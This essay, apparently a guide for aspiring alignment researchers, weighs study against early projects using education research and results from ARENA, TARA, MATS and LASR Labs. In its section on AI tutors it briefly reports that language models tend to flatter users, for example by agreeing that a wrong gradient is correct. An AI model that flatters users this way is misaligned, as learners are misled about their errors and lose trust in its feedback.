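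But at $r = 0.5$ the plans for 12 and 36 months differ by little more than a week of study, so the disagreement about timelines hardly matters. In much of empirical alignment research, people can learn a lot from projects, so an early start makes sense even if AI progress turns out to be slow. Ord's 2038 is more than 11 years away, and even with $r = 0$ the best $T$ for a horizon of 11 years is only about 11 months.

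Theory is different if it requires subjects that take much longer to learn ($\tau = 12$) and that research doesn't teach ($r = 0$). The best length of study is then about 5 months for a 12-month horizon and 27 months for an 11-year one. A would-be theorist who follows Wentworth's broad programme is betting heavily on long timelines, unlike an interpretability beginner who spends two months on the basics.

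Lasting knowledge here means mainly the mathematical core, so the argument gives little support for spending a year reading recent papers, which is what endless preparation often involves.

### Rules for stopping

Since people who are studying seldom feel finished, mentors suggest stopping rules that don't depend on that feeling. The simplest is Nanda's cap of one month, which keeps the list of prerequisites from growing because each new book has to replace something else. Part-time learners can count the cap in hours instead of weeks. However, someone who started with very little background may reach the limit still unable to run an experiment.

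Another common rule is to take one or two machine learning classes and then do many manageable projects, preferably with a mentor or good collaborators. Limiting the number of classes keeps people from taking one course after another. A third introductory class mostly repeats the first two, but it feels productive because the student gets most of the answers right. A class covers topics in a more sensible order and leaves fewer hidden gaps than studying for a fixed number of hours, but it can take much longer because a university course runs for a whole term whether or not the student needs all of it.

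The weekend project that Nanda suggested to the undecided graduate guards against choosing an area by reading about it. Bailey's experience shows why reading can be a poor guide. Studying interpretability went well for a while, because many of the exercises called for engineering skill and the linear algebra was useful. Bailey then did a two-week research sprint with a teammate as part of a second application to MATS, but struggled to keep up in the first week, had no idea what to do alone in the second, and gave up. Bailey concluded that interpretability research was the wrong kind of work, but had already accepted six months of funding to do it. An earlier weekend of real research, without a tutorial to follow, might have given some warning while requiring much less time and commitment.

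Someone can learn from a weekend project that they dislike the daily work or can't get started, but a failure may only mean that the project was badly chosen. Two or three attempts on different questions would be better evidence and would still take the programmer only a month or two.

People who struggle to stop studying could limit the share of their time they spend on it. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* recommends 60% theory and 40% practice, instead of the 90% and 10% that the developer now regrets. For the programmer, this would mean six hours of study and four of experiments each week. With this rule, nobody has to decide when they are ready, and the first experiment happens in the first week. But four hours a week is very little for a project, and a person who returns to their code only on weekends may spend much of that time remembering what they were doing.

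Deadlines are still useful after preparation ends, because projects can also go on indefinitely. The same developer spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project that began at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, which is close to the programmer's ten hours a week for a year. The team got a paper into a workshop at a major conference, but the developer thinks they should have stopped and published what they had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. The developer now advises starting with projects of one to two months that senior researchers or the community have approved.

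Bailey set a limit on the whole career change, planning to leave the field after failing to get a job in it and being refused funding twice. Such a rule prevents people from spending years on unsuccessful applications. It can also keep them going after a first rejection, since they have already decided that one failure isn't enough to quit. It works best if they write it down before they are disappointed or attached to a project.

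Most of these rules are meant for people who prepare too much, but some readers prepare too little. *7 traps* mentions the "law of equal and opposite advice", meaning that for each trap, someone could also go too far in the other direction. Someone who has finished four courses and never run an experiment should probably adopt the one-month cap and treat it as already reached. Taking a class would be better for a person who has abandoned three projects because they couldn't follow their own code.

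Starting too early is usually easier to recover from than preparing too long. Someone who attempts a reinforcement learning project that is far beyond them loses a few days and some confidence, and now has a reason to take a course. But a person can study for a year too long without noticing anything wrong, because the exercises keep going well.

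## What experiments on teaching say about the order of learning

Nobody has randomly assigned newcomers to a year of textbooks or a year of projects to see which works better, but education researchers have tested a much smaller version of the question. They teach two groups the same topic, let one group try problems before the lesson and the other only after it, and give everyone the same test.

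They usually report the result as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points and one group's average is 5 points higher than the other's, then $d = 0.5$, and the average student in the higher-scoring group does better than about 69% of the other group.

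### Mastery learning

Mastery learning comes closest to the way Justin Skycak recommends studying. A class takes a short test after each unit, and students who do badly get extra help and another test before they move on. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom made the most famous claim for it in 1984, that students who worked to a mastery standard and had a tutor scored two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above an ordinary class. The average tutored student scored higher than 98% of that class, a difference that Skycak calls monumental in *Bloom's Two-Sigma Problem*. For mastery learning without a tutor, Bloom reported a gain of about one standard deviation.

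According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, tutoring was not the only thing that raised the scores, and nobody has replicated the result. Reviews of many more studies found smaller effects. In 1990, James Kulik and colleagues averaged 108 evaluations of mastery learning and found an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. Robert Slavin's 1987 review found modest gains on the experimenters' own tests but almost none on standardised tests. Students in mastery classes may mostly learn the particular material their teachers plan to test.

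These studies give the programmer a reason to check each step before going on, for example by redoing a chapter's exercises a week later. They are weaker evidence for finishing the foundations before starting a project, because they compared two ways of running a course and nobody in either group was doing research.

### Worked examples and working memory

A worked example is a problem with every step of its solution written out. Beginners generally learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves, and John Sweller's cognitive load theory offers an explanation. People can hold only about four new items in working memory at once. Beginners who try to solve a problem use up their working memory searching for the next step and have little left for noticing the general method.

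What counts as one item depends on the person. Suppose an exercise is to record a model's activity at the middle layer on the last token. A newcomer has to keep in mind what a layer is, what a token is, how a hook works, what each dimension of the recorded array represents, and how Python counts from the end of a list. Someone who has done this a dozen times treats it as a single step. Cognitive load theorists call the number of items a person must consider together *element interactivity*. It depends on the material and falls as the person learns.

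Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, examined how worked examples help students. They had randomly assigned 115 university students to solve six open-ended statistics problems with or without worked examples, and all the students had to justify their answers. Part of the benefit of worked examples came from better justifications, which tied a statistical claim to the facts of the case. This part was larger for students who knew less beforehand or had less working memory. An earlier analysis of a different group of students also found that worked examples helped, but it did not find that justifications were the reason, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

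The advantage shrinks as people learn more and eventually reverses, which is called the expertise reversal effect. A person who already has a method must either read through steps they don't need or reconcile the printed method with their own, and both take up working memory. A recent meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues, described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 60 studies of almost 6,000 people. Bichler and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence for the reversal. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) covers studies outside schoolwork, in which experienced technical trainees learned less than expected from instructions that worked very well for others.

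A detailed tutorial could therefore help the programmer write their first hook but slow them down by their twentieth. Someone can also be an expert in one part of a task and a beginner in another. A mathematician taking an interpretability course may find the explanation of projections tedious but still need every line of the code explained.

### The argument over minimal guidance

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, used the worked-example findings to criticise discovery, problem-based, experiential and inquiry-based teaching in general. They argued that almost all controlled experiments favour showing people explicitly what to do when the material is new to them. A columnist in Communications of the ACM applied the argument to computing. The columnist found it unintuitive, because programming seemed the obvious way to learn to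 program, but accepted it as strong evidence against the usual way of teaching computing.

Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn replied in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning* (2007) that Kirschner and colleagues had mixed up very different kinds of teaching. In discovery learning, students are on their own. In problem-based learning, a group of medical students might start with a patient's symptoms, but a tutor asks them questions, the course gives them a way to organise what they know, and someone teaches them the physiology once they see why they need it. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues call this support scaffolding and argue that it reduces the load on working memory, which is also Sweller's aim.

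Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) were not persuaded. They thought another group of defenders of problem-based learning contradicted itself by agreeing that guidance matters and then having students look for solutions that a teacher could provide.

By this point both sides agreed that leaving beginners alone with a problem works badly, and they disagreed only about when to help them. Neel Nanda's route into interpretability is closer to problem-based learning than to discovery learning. He names the techniques to learn, supplies exercises whose results are roughly known, and tells people when to give up on an approach. A programmer who picks an ambitious idea from a forum and works on it alone for three months gets none of this help, and neither side defends learning that way.

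Medical schools have used problem-based learning for decades, so reviewers can compare its effects on what students know and on what they can do. In 2003, Filip Dochy and colleagues combined 43 studies, mostly from medical education. Students taught through problems were better at applying knowledge ($d$ of about 0.46) but did somewhat worse on tests of the knowledge itself (about −0.22). Two unusual studies accounted for much of the negative result. *A Systematic Review of Reviews on Problem-Based Learning and Its Effectiveness* (Amoa-Danquah and Carbonneau, 2025) covered 22 studies, again mainly from healthcare, and found better professional competencies but mixed results for theoretical knowledge.

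If this holds for alignment, learning through projects should suit someone who needs to run a linear probe and interpret it. It should suit a theorist less well if their work depends on recalling a lot of mathematics. Medical students also work on cases that their teachers chose and already understand, which is usually not true of a newcomer's own project.

### Kapur's football problem

Since 2008 the learning scientist Manu Kapur has argued that students should sometimes attempt a problem they will almost certainly get wrong before anyone teaches them the method. He calls this productive failure. The teaching that follows starts from the students' own attempts.

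*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) includes the full text of the football problem, which is given to students who have not yet learned about standard deviation. The students see how many goals three strikers scored in each of 20 years and have to invent a formula that shows which striker is the most consistent. All three average 14 goals a year, with a worst year of 9 and a best year of 19, so neither the average nor the range distinguishes them.

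Some students measure a player's consistency by adding up the changes in his goals from each year to the next. The totals are 54 for Dave Backhand, 84 for Mike Arwen and 91 for Ivan Right, which makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right. Arwen's total is high because his goals mostly alternate between slightly good and slightly bad years. The standard deviation, which depends on distances from the average, is 2.4 for Backhand, 2.6 for Arwen and 3.4 for Right, so Arwen is nearly as consistent as Backhand. Students who have tried adding up the yearly changes have a reason to ask why the real formula measures from a fixed point, a question that may never occur to students who were just given the formula.

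*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) tested this on 74 boys aged 14 and 15 in two classes at a school in Singapore. The same teacher taught both classes for four periods. One class worked on the football problem in groups of three for the first two periods and had ordinary teaching only in the last two. The other had teaching and practice throughout, plus homework. The groups in the first class produced about seven solutions each, but no group found the standard deviation.

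| Test questions (scored out of 10) | Tried first | Taught first | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard deviation | 8.70 | 8.69 | 0.0 |
| Comparing datasets | 7.39 | 5.97 | 0.6 |
| Judging flawed formulas | 6.12 | 3.01 | 1.4 |

An effect of 1.4 is very large for an experiment on teaching, and there are two reasons to think it is too high. Each method was tested in only one class, so any other difference between the classes would look like an effect of the method. The questions about flawed formulas also resemble the work that the class that tried first had just been doing with its own formulas.

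Kapur and Bielaczyc then tested whether something easier would work as well as the struggle. In a second experiment, with 54 students, one class studied and ranked seven solutions that earlier students had invented and the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. This class still did worse than the class that invented its own solutions, by about one standard deviation on judging flawed formulas. In a third experiment, with 57 students, the teacher explained ten important features of the standard deviation, such as why the distances have to be made positive. The class that had struggled first was again better at judging flawed formulas, but no longer had a clear lead on anything else.

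In a later randomised trial, students who studied their peers' failed attempts before the lesson learned more than students who were taught first, but not more than students who had made failed attempts of their own. Reading write-ups of failed alignment projects might help newcomers in a similar way.

*Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) also describes a comparison of 302 students at three schools with very different mathematics results. Students who tried problems before being taught did better at all three schools, and weaker students invented nearly as many solutions as stronger ones. In another study, of 109 students, hints during the attempt made trying first less effective. Loibl and Rummel found that hints improved the attempts but made no significant difference to what students learned. A mentor who sees a mini-project going slightly wrong may therefore not need to step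 in at once.

### When trying first stops helping

In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur published a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that students who tried problems before instruction scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and transfer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. At that difference, a randomly chosen student who tried problems first would outscore a randomly chosen student from the other group about 60% of the time. The order made no real difference to how well students carried out procedures, such as calculations.

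The effect reached 0.58 in studies that followed Kapur's design principles closely. But researchers tended to follow those principles much more closely when they assigned whole classes to a method than when they randomised individual students, so the strongest results come disproportionately from the less controlled studies. Sinha and Kapur also searched for studies among papers that cited Kapur's work, so they probably missed much of the research on worked examples.

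Pupils in grades two to five were an exception and did slightly better when the teaching came first. In two randomised experiments at a school in Victoria, Australia, teaching first had a much larger advantage. The pupils, aged about ten, had to work out which light bulb was most efficient. They spent 15 minutes on problems either before or after a 25-minute lesson. In the other slot they did an unrelated reading task, so that both groups had the same lesson at the same time.

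In the first experiment, with 64 pupils, the group that had the lesson first led by 0.56 on problems like those in the lesson. Its lead on less familiar problems could have been chance. The second experiment, with 71 pupils, added a step, calculating the light energy from the heat energy. The pupils who had the lesson first led by 0.57 on similar problems and 0.56 on unfamiliar ones, and their average scores were almost 50% higher.

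Cognitive load theorists would attribute the result to complexity, since the experimenters counted eight interacting elements in the easier version and twelve in the harder one. Kapur could point to age, since the pupils were younger than the students his method suits best. Fyfe (2014) compared instruction before and after problem solving in young children and also found no advantage for solving first. In *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, Chen and Kalyuga (2020) suggest that element interactivity may be one reason the two research traditions keep getting opposite results. To decide between complexity and age, experimenters would need to give adults both simple and complex material.

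*Problem‑solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) describes a course that offered students voluntary problems before the relevant teaching. Four successive cohorts did better in the final exam than cohorts from before the change, by 0.28 to 0.59. Participation was associated with up to 16% of the variation in students' results. This is the closest match to what a newcomer to alignment has to learn, but there was no control group, and keen students may be more likely both to do optional problems and to pass exams.

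In *DIY productive failure* (2019), Chowrira, Smith and colleagues ran a larger comparison in first-year biology. 295 students tried problems first, while 279 learned the same two topics through active learning rather than lectures alone. The course's instructors designed the lessons. Kapur and Roll count the study among those that show a benefit from trying problems first.

They are fairly specific about which problems are suitable:

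- Learners can make some progress with what they already know, and can approach the problem in several ways.
- They can judge for themselves whether an attempt makes sense.
- The calculations are light enough to leave time for thinking.
- Someone then teaches the standard method and compares it with the learners' attempts.

Good problems often take two or three revisions to design. Kapur and Roll recommend the method for only three to five important concepts in a semester, and not for practising procedures. Many early research projects don't meet most of these conditions. If a beginner's fine-tuning run produces nonsense after 16 hours, they may not know whether the data, the settings or the code caused it, and nobody is there to explain the standard solution.

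### From lessons to research

The experiments change the order of a lesson by minutes or days, while advisers disagree about months or years. In most of these experiments, both groups eventually got the same instruction, but someone who starts research early may never study topics that a foundations-first student would. The two policies therefore differ in how much people learn from books as well as when. Tests soon after a lesson also show little about forgetting, and Alex Turner forgot much of what he had learned from his textbooks. The Australian pupils took tests one day and six days after the lesson, and Kapur's students in the football study with 133 participants took theirs the next day.

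Teachers also know the answer to the football problem, but a researcher who fails to find a good measure of deception may be unable to look one up, because nobody may have found one yet. The experiments are therefore most relevant to learning existing techniques, such as probing and steering. They provide much less evidence about research taste, since none of the students had to choose a question.

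Education researchers have studied how students learn to design experiments, a skill that research requires. Kapur and Bielaczyc describe a study by David Klahr and Milena Nigam in which students left to experiment on their own learned less about changing one variable at a time than students whose teachers explained it. In Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis, teaching first also worked slightly better for general skills of this kind. One proposed reason is that a badly designed experiment still gives a result, so learners don't notice that they have failed, as with the 91% probe. This is another reason to learn the standard controls before the first project.

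Motivation is harder to judge from these studies because the students had to attend. Problem-driven teaching generally increases students' motivation, and the increase is larger when a single course uses it than when a whole curriculum does. People learning alone can quit at any time, so keeping them interested may matter more than a difference of a third of a standard deviation in test scores.

In the earlier model of how long to prepare, $r$ was how fast someone learns from doing research compared with studying. These experiments suggest that, for beginners, $r$ depends heavily on guidance. It is probably low for someone working alone on a vague idea, and much higher for someone whose project has known steps, a roughly known result and somebody to ask. A complete beginner doesn't have to finish a long course before starting practical work, but that work should at first be mostly worked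 examples.

The programmer could start by studying a complete solution to the happiness exercise, explaining to themselves what each line does and why. They could then delete the code that chooses the tokens and write it again, and later do the same for the hook. Finally, they could build a vector for a different concept without a solution to consult. Cognitive load theorists recommend removing help gradually in this way, and the whole sequence would take only a few evenings.

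For a few central ideas, the programmer could try a problem before reading the solution. Before looking up balanced accuracy, for example, they could spend half an hour inventing a score that sensibly separates the deception probe with 91% accuracy from the program that calls everything honest. The arithmetic is easy, several answers are reasonable, and they can see that a score is bad if it rewards a program that uses no information from the model. They should then read the standard definition and work out what their own version missed.

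A physicist who already knows linear algebra and statistics should need less of this guidance. *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure* reports that students tended to learn more from failed attempts if they had done better in mathematics before or came up with more varied solutions. The physicist has more mathematics to build solutions from. They could try to find a direction in a model's activity that represents some concept before reading how others do it, then compare methods. Another introductory course in linear algebra would teach them little, and its step-by-step explanations might even hinder their learning. But if they have never used PyTorch, they should follow worked examples for the code, just as the programmer would for the mathematics.

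## Results of bootcamps and mentored research programmes

Some newcomers get this kind of guidance from a bootcamp such as ARENA or a fellowship such as MATS. In the earlier model, a bootcamp speeds up study by compressing the foundations into a few weeks, while a mentor raises $r$ by filling gaps in a newcomer's knowledge as a project exposes them. Both kinds of programme report encouraging results, but they rarely compare their participants with anyone else.

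### ARENA's first two cohorts of 2026

ARENA held its eighth bootcamp from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working toward one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. The 26 rated their own competence out of 10 before the course and on its last day. They also estimated how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone.

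| Week | Eighth cohort, before → after | Weeks to learn alone | Seventh cohort, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals (optional) | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 | 6.2 → 8.7 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 → 7.0 |
| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 | 4.5 → 7.9 |

The fifth week was for a capstone project, which these ratings don't cover.

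The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for four weeks of teaching, so participants thought they had learned about 2.4 times as fast as they would have alone. The perceived advantage was largest in reinforcement learning and almost disappeared in evaluations. Someone who can get help with only one of these subjects should probably choose reinforcement learning.

The seventh cohort, in January and February, had 29 participants from about 370 applicants. They gave nearly the same estimate, 9.4 weeks. At the end, they rated themselves higher in every subject than the eighth cohort did, but this doesn't show that the earlier course was better. Seven of them had worked as software engineers for over a year, compared with four in the eighth cohort. ARENA had also added new material by the summer, and some participants said they got through only about half of the interpretability week.

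The programmer with ten hours a week would need about 38 weeks to fit in 9.6 full-time weeks of study, and probably more, since ARENA's participants had a head start. But ARENA closed applications for its eighth cohort on 8 March, 11 weeks before the course began. By participants' own estimates, the course saves less than six weeks, so anyone who stops studying while they wait loses more time than they gain. About 95% of applicants never start the course.

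Bootcamps may help mainly by getting people to learn the material at all, rather than by teaching it faster. One ARENA participant said they could have learned the material almost as fast alone, but that the programme "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen." Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone.

### How far to trust the ratings

Nobody tested ARENA's participants, and self-ratings are hard to interpret even when people are honest. In the eighth cohort, average confidence in building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6, while confidence in reinforcement learning as a whole rose only from 3.0 to 6.0. Participants may have learned the exercises well but also realised how much they still had to learn about the subject, in which case the broader rating understates their progress.

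ARENA tried to check the accuracy of participants' first self-ratings by asking them in hindsight how accurate those ratings had been. Most of the eighth cohort thought their ratings had been about right, while the seventh cohort split roughly evenly between too high, too low and correct. Errors in both directions partly cancel in an average, but the check still relies on participants' judgment of themselves.

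Without a control group, it is also impossible to tell how much participants would have improved by other means. If the material takes 9.6 weeks to learn alone, four weeks of studying alone would have covered about 40% of it, so participants who actually did that work would have made some of the improvement without the course.

Employment outcomes are even weaker evidence of the course's effect. Six participants in the eighth cohort finished with confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Two others said that attending had led directly to a hiring process that was still under way.

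### A study of boot camps with a comparison group

The evidence on short courses for doctoral students is better. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) followed 294 people who began life science doctorates at 53 American institutions in 2014. Forty-eight of them attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or a "bridge" programme of four to eight weeks, just before or after their first year.

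Students submitted a research report or proposal they had written alone before the doctorate, and another at the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists, who did not know which student had written each one, scored them on skills such as framing a hypothesis, choosing controls and drawing conclusions from data. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed the students' confidence and sense of belonging.

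The courses had no detectable benefit across 115 comparisons. Two or four comparisons passed the usual significance test, depending on the control variables, and all favoured students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six significant results, and none of those found remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Students in earlier studies had been very satisfied with their boot camps. Feldon and colleagues explain the contradiction with research on how people judge their own learning. People remember more when they spread practice over a long period, but concentrated practice feels more effective. In an earlier experiment, first-year students took the same statistics course over either eight weeks or six months, and those on the longer course did better in tests during the course and right after it. ARENA's intense month in London could easily produce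 the same illusion, and the programme collects its final ratings on the last day, before participants have had time to forget what they learned.

The study also has weaknesses. Students were not randomly assigned to the courses, and 48 is a small group. By a rough calculation, one comparison between groups of 48 and 246 would miss a true advantage of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word (2017) adds that the study combined programmes with different aims. If one course improves students' writing and another improves their statistics, averaging over both could hide each effect. Word helps run two-day computing workshops for researchers, and so has a stake in whether short workshops work.

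As Word points out, the doctoral students who skipped a boot camp still had a supervisor, coursework and two years of research in which to catch up. A programmer whom ARENA turns down may have none of these. ARENA also teaches specific techniques that many participants have never used, whereas Feldon and colleagues measured general research skills. The study is therefore most relevant to people who are about to join a mentored programme anyway. They would probably learn most of ARENA's techniques there, so a bootcamp beforehand may make little difference after a year or two.

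### The same material on Saturdays

Word agrees that a course spread over months is better when one is available. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught part of ARENA's curriculum this way over 14 weeks in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5, working in pairs with help from a remote teaching assistant. They also studied for about three and a half hours during the week, bringing the total to about 11 hours, close to what the programmer has. They covered roughly one day of ARENA material each week, skipped reinforcement learning, and spent the last three weeks on projects.

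Nineteen of TARA's 21 participants finished. On average, those who finished put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8%, and nine put it at 30% or lower. These estimates aren't directly comparable with TARA's completion rate, because TARA taught only part of the curriculum and only people who had finished gave estimates. But the results support what the ARENA participant said about structure. TARA also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from everyone and returned 165 to those who finished, which a group of friends studying together could easily copy.

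TARA did not test whether its participants remembered more than they would have after a full-time bootcamp. Since both programmes use the same exercises, someone could find out fairly easily by giving both groups the same practical test six months after they finish.

### MATS and LASR Labs

The most detailed recent data on MATS come from its survey of former fellows in the third quarter of 2025, which 123 answered. An analysis of MATS (2026), dated 10 May, includes the results. It names no author and is on a separate website, but it uses MATS's internal records and recommends changes to how MATS chooses its fellows, so somebody working for MATS probably wrote it.

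The survey asked how the fellowship had helped:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from staff | 13 |

According to the written summary on MATS's results page, alumni mentioned skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills come first in the table. The summary is right only if the rows for a stronger CV, connections and references are combined, which gives 75 mentions. Either way, many fellows got something from MATS besides knowledge. Someone who studied alone for the same three months might learn as much but have more trouble finding a job.

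The job figures in the same analysis are less reliable. They show 94% of the latest cohort working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the categories overlap heavily or the data contain a mistake. According to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and the survey gives an upper bound on MATS's effect. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS gives a lower figure of about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security.

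London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs organises its 13-week programme around a single paper. Participants spend the first week learning about and criticising a handful of possible projects, which gives them practice in research taste. They then work in teams of three or four under an experienced supervisor for 12 weeks. In its latest call for applications, LASR Labs states that 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its examples of employers include a grantmaker and the EU's AI Act office, so the figure doesn't measure research ability alone.

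The papers are firmer evidence, because outside reviewers judged them. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort. That is only a handful of papers, because each cohort has few teams, but it shows that people can produce publishable work within three months under supervision. However, LASR looks for applicants with machine learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, and some already have doctorates, so participants don't start as beginners.

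### What a fair comparison would require

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked for better evidence from 17 training programmes, including ARENA, MATS and LASR. Thomas-Walters found that none had published results for a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR's 90% figure appeared only in recruitment posts.

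The lack of comparisons matters because these programmes choose people who were already likely to succeed. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated might well have entered alignment research anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. He also said that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure relies on the fellows' own guesses.

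Rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone above 80. Scores are noisy, so people with 79 and 81 probably differ very little in ability. If 75% of those just above the line work in AI safety 18 months later, and 60% of those just below it do, the programme's effect is about 15 percentage points, even though it could truthfully advertise the 75% figure.

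A regression discontinuity design would compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's admission cutoff. Programmes already have the scores, and many of the career outcomes are public, but programmes would need a legal basis for using old applications this way. Most cohorts are too small to study separately, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling them. The result would apply only to people near the cutoff, who may gain more or less than the strongest applicants.

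*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) makes a somewhat similar comparison in medicine. It studied 3,075 male medical graduates whom the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) interviewed for a research programme between 1965 and 1975. Those who got in spent two or three years working under NIH scientists. Afterwards they were twice as likely to take research-focused jobs as similar applicants who were interviewed but did not attend the programme. They also published more and won more grants throughout their careers.

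The Vietnam War makes this evidence stronger because the programme counted as military service, so many young doctors applied to avoid the draft, including some with little interest in research. Enthusiasm therefore explains less of the difference than it might for MATS. But the NIH still picked the people it thought most capable, and Azoulay and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences. Some rejected applicants may also have spent those years in the military, which would make the programme look better than it would if compared with an ordinary medical career.

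The NIH programme lasted about ten times as long as MATS's initial 12 weeks. Participants also took evening courses in basic science while they did their research. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked there, thought trainees needed both a problem of their own choosing and some organised basic knowledge to build on later. The trainees had already completed medical school, so the programme is a model for combining study and research, but not for skipping the foundations.

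### What the results say about order

None of these programmes admits complete beginners. ARENA tests applicants' coding before admitting them, and LASR and MATS both select for technical skill. Their results therefore show that people with a reasonable foundation can learn quickly from courses and supervised projects. They don't show how the same people would have done with another six months of study first, or with less preparation. Nor is the success of LASR's alumni evidence that an early start would work for someone LASR rejected because they had never trained a model.

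Feldon and colleagues raise the possibility that boot camps in data analysis come too early. They cite research suggesting that graduate students improve little at experimental design and data analysis until they can use the literature well and form testable hypotheses. This would support learning skills in sequence, but the sequence would start with reading papers and forming hypotheses. Students get some practice at both from a small replication, but none from a year of linear algebra.

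ARENA could test the order directly by randomly assigning half of its participants to do projects in the first and last weeks, and the other half to get more teaching instead of the first project. Experts who didn't know which group each participant was in could then score the final projects. With 26 people, the test would usually detect a difference only if it was very large, about 1.1 standard deviations. Three cohorts combined, about a year's intake, would lower this to roughly 0.6. All participants would need enough Python to attempt the first project, so the experiment wouldn't show how little a person can know and still learn from a project.

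## How AI assistants change the cost of learning late

How much someone needs to know before they can learn from a project depends partly on who can answer their questions. Someone rejected by every bootcamp can still ask a language model, and can also have it write and run the experiment. Asking for explanations makes it easier to learn a prerequisite late, but someone who hands over the experiment may not notice that they need the prerequisite.

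A rough calculation shows how these effects compare. Suppose a topic would take the programmer 10 hours to study in advance. If they skip it, a project turns out to require it with probability $p$. They then notice the gap with probability $q$ and spend $L$ hours filling it, or fail to notice and lose $E$ hours to a silent error. The average cost of waiting, in hours, is

$$p\,\left[\,qL + (1-q)E\,\right].$$

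With invented values of $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.9$, $L = 15$ and $E = 60$, waiting takes 5.9 hours on average, so the programmer should skip the topic. A tutor that cuts $L$ to 5 reduces this to 3.2 hours. But if an AI also writes the code and this lowers $q$ to 0.5, the average rises to 9.8 hours, even with the tutor. For a topic that nearly every project requires, such as held-out data, $p$ might be 0.9, which would raise the average to 29 hours. An AI that pointed out the gap without being asked would raise $q$ instead, so a lot depends on how well models check work, as well as on how well they do it.

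### Using a model as a tutor

In his September 2025 guide, Neel Nanda observes that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. He thinks newcomers who don't use them regularly are probably missing a lot. Most of his advice on learning with them is about how to ask:

- Put the paper in question, or the source code of the library, into the model's context window, which holds the text it can read while it answers.
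- Get two answers to the same question side by side.
- Describe each technique to the model in your own words, with a survey of the field's methods in the context window, and revise the description until the model finds no more mistakes.
- When asking for criticism, pretend that somebody else did the work, because models tend to flatter the person they are talking to.

Suppose the programmer has calculated a gradient of 8 for the toy network with a residual connection, where the right answer is 24. If they ask whether 8 is correct, the model may agree. Nanda would have them write that someone else got 8, that it looks wrong, and that they want to explain the mistake to that person. This wording can introduce the opposite bias, since a model told that an answer looks wrong may find fault with a correct one. The programmer can test for this by using the same wording with an answer they know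 is right.

An AI tutor weakens Justin Skycak's objection that people who start from a goal can't tell which topic they are missing. A model can look at a learner's incorrect gradient calculation and identify the rule they left out, but only if the learner shows it the work. Someone who is pleased with a deception probe's 91% accuracy won't think to ask the model for help unless they habitually ask what could be wrong with every result.

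Nanda found his MATS fellows in early 2025 strikingly better than those from about six months earlier, and he attributes a good part of the improvement to better language models. He had no comparison group, and he may also have become better at choosing and teaching fellows. The fellows used the models to write code as well as to learn, so their improvement is weak evidence that the models work well as tutors.

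*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly show that AI help can improve performance on the task at hand while leaving people's later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The outcome varies substantially with the design of the interaction. Bastani and colleagues, cited in *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), concluded from evidence in high-school mathematics that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning.

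### Learning a new library with and without AI

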